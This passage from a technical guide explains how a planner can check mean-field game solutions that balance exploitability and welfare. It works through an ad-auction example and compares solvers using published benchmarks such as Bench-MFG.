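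Solvers that use learned best responses add another risk. The methods in *ApproxED* (2023) search for equilibria by minimising an estimate of exploitability built from such responses, and they outperformed earlier methods on several games with continuous actions. But minimising an estimate can produce policies whose exploitability is underestimated. After using such a method, the planner should train a best response from scratch against the final policy. The policy fails this check if the new response gains much more than the solver's estimate.

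Exact computation is preferable whenever it is feasible. *Approximate exploitability* reports that, in a small poker game, computing an exact best response takes 30 microseconds, while learning an approximate one takes 150 seconds. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed exact exploitability in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for games with about 6 to 27 million distinct decision situations. They warn against judging policies by matches between them, because the results can be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. Matches can also understate weaknesses. In the small poker game, one trained agent lost 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium opponent, but the best possible opponent would have won about 2.4.

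### Compare with the two endpoints

The planner should next compute the two endpoint policies, one by solving only for the equilibrium and the other by maximizing only welfare. If an intermediate policy has lower exploitability than the computed equilibrium, or higher welfare than the computed optimum, the solver failed at that endpoint. Guo and colleagues computed both endpoints and got similar results from two other algorithms at the equilibrium endpoint.

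The planner should also work out as much as possible without the solver. In the welfare formula, the advertisers' and publisher's terms add to ln S, so payments cancel. Sales are always $2 per click, so welfare depends only on the number of clicks. Welfare is therefore highest when the advertisement with the highest click-through rate always wins, which yields about 57 clicks per 100 auctions and a welfare of −1.213.

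If everybody bids $2, the advertiser with the highest rate always wins and no advertiser can gain by changing its bid, so this policy is both an equilibrium and the social optimum. The experiment has a trade-off only because its list of bids leaves out $2, the value of a click. In the appendix's comparison, a click was worth $5, the list included that bid, and all three equilibrium algorithms recommended it.

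### Restart from other points and try other solvers

Guo and colleagues saw no need to average over several runs because their setup has no randomness. Restarts are still necessary, because a deterministic solver can stop at different local optima from different starting points. The check fails if the best few runs disagree on the weighted sum, or if one run is far better than all the others.

Different runs can reach low exploitability with different policies. Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench-MFG*, compared eight algorithms on a range of mean-field games. In one game, people choose where to go on a beach with two bars and prefer crowded places, so everyone gathering at either bar is an equilibrium. Two of the algorithms settled on different bars. Welfare is the same at both because the bars are mirror images, but if one were better, exploitability wouldn't show which one the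 solver had reached. Magnino and colleagues therefore recommend displaying the policy and the distribution it produces as well as the exploitability.

They also generated random games to see how the algorithms perform under different conditions. The table shows average exploitability over ten games of each type.

| Algorithm | 5 states, 5 actions | 25 states, 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeated best responses** | 1.65 | 0.001 |
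| **Fictitious play** | 0.62 | 0.003 |
| **Online mirror descent** | 2.31 | 1.44 |
| **Particle swarm** | 0.23 | 3.86 |

The two types of game also differ in how the population affects rewards, so size alone may not explain the differences. Particle swarm, which searches with many candidate policies at once, was the best of the eight methods on the small games and the worst on the large ones. With 400 states, its exploitability was still about 5.3 after 432 seconds, while several simpler methods got below 0.001 in about 180 seconds or less. A planner who uses particle swarm to search for a good weighted sum should therefore be cautious when the policy has many parameters.

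Averages can also hide failures. Repeated best responses had a standard deviation of 3.3 on the small games, twice the average, so the method probably did very badly on a few games and well on the rest. Magnino and colleagues advise trying this simple method first because a more complex one may be unnecessary.

*Bench-MFG* covers only finite-state games in which the population has settled into a steady distribution, and its algorithms search for equilibria without considering welfare. It therefore helps a planner choose a solver for the equilibrium endpoint, but not for the policies in between.

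### Remove dominated policies

Before discarding dominated policies (those that another policy beats on both objectives), the planner should add simple policies that anyone could propose without a solver. If a simple policy dominates a computed one, the solver has failed.

The table shows what happens in the auction when the three click-through rates are again equally common, with exploitability measured using the five permitted bids.

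| Policy | Clicks per 100 auctions | Welfare | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommended bids, random tie-breaking** | 53.5 | −1.259 | 0.062 |
| **Recommended bids, higher rate wins ties** | 57.3 | −1.213 | 0.048 |
| **Everyone bids $2.50** | 57.3 | −1.213 | 0.023 |
| **Everyone bids $2 (not on the list)** | 57.3 | −1.213 | 0 |

Having everyone bid $2.50 is less exploitable than the recommended policy under either treatment of ties, and its welfare is at least as high. The recommended policy is therefore not Pareto-efficient, even among policies that use only the permitted bids. The small penalties in the solver could explain this, since they effectively reduce the weight on exploitability. The solver could also have reached a local optimum or stopped too early, at 1,500 iterations.

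### Break welfare down by group

Total welfare can rise while one group does much worse. In the auction, this is easy to miss because any payment change that lowers the advertisers' term in the formula raises the publisher's term by the same amount. In the plots by Guo and colleagues, publisher welfare runs from about 0.02 to 0.04 and advertiser welfare from about 11 down to 6.

An advertiser's sales per dollar spent are S ÷ P, not the plotted advertiser welfare. According to the appendix, P already includes the probability of a click, and the welfare formula multiplies it by C again. Sales are about $1.20 per dollar spent when advertiser welfare is 11 and about $0.70 when it is 6, so advertisers lose money whenever the plotted figure is below about 9. Under the recommended bids, they get back 78 cents per dollar with random tie-breaking, or 84 cents if the higher rate wins ties.

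The planner should therefore report each group's result in ordinary units and compare it with what the group would get by leaving. Here, an advertiser can leave by bidding zero, which costs nothing. The policy fails this check because advertisers with click-through rates of 0.4 and 0.6 would do better by leaving.

### Simulate a finite population

The mean-field model assumes that advertisers face a new random sample of rivals in every auction. In a small market, the same few may meet repeatedly. Suppose the same five advertisers always compete, exactly two of them have a click-through rate of 0.6, and everyone bids $2.50. Those two tie every time, so each wins half of the auctions and loses 50 cents per click, or 15 cents per auction on average. Each could avoid this loss by bidding less. In the mean-field model, their gain from departing from the recommended bid is only 6 cents.

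To find such problems, the planner can simulate the actual number of agents, with their actual characteristics, and compare welfare and exploitability with the model's predictions. A gap that stays large when the simulation runs for longer is a warning sign, because that rules out sampling error.

Sampling error can also exaggerate exploitability. If the planner estimates the gain from many departures and picks the largest, that estimate is likely to be too high. To avoid this, the planner can choose the departure using one set of simulated auctions and measure its gain on another. Rudolph and colleagues took a similar precaution when comparing algorithms. They chose the five best settings for each algorithm in one round of training, then retrained with those settings using ten new random seeds.

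### Test partial compliance and joint departures

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that advertisers may not follow recommendations, and suggest adding a model that predicts how likely each advertiser is to comply. A simpler test is to let a growing share of agents switch to their best alternative, then recompute welfare and how much the remaining agents would gain by switching. The policy fails if welfare falls sharply, or if that gain grows as more agents switch, because a few agents switching could then lead many more to do the same.

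Having everybody bid $2.50 passes this test. If some advertisers switch to $2, the advertiser with the highest click-through rate still always wins, so shoppers click just as often. The gain from switching shrinks as more advertisers switch, because costly ties at $2.50 become rarer. But the publisher's revenue falls by 20% once everyone has switched.

Even when exploitability is zero, advertisers may be able to gain by departing from the recommended bids together. When everyone bids $2, the winner pays about $1 per auction on average. If one agency manages all five advertisers' bids, it can bid $2 for the advertisement with the highest click-through rate and zero for the others. The winner then pays nothing, which raises the advertisers' profits by an average of 20 cents each per auction. None of them could gain by breaking this arrangement, since outbidding the chosen winner would cost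 at least as much as the click is worth.

To detect this, the planner can compute coalition exploitability for groups that could realistically coordinate, such as clients of the same agency. The policy fails this check if a group's average gain is much larger than what any member could gain alone. The publisher could limit the damage by setting a minimum price per click. As long as the minimum is no more than $2, bidding $2 remains the best choice for an advertiser acting alone.
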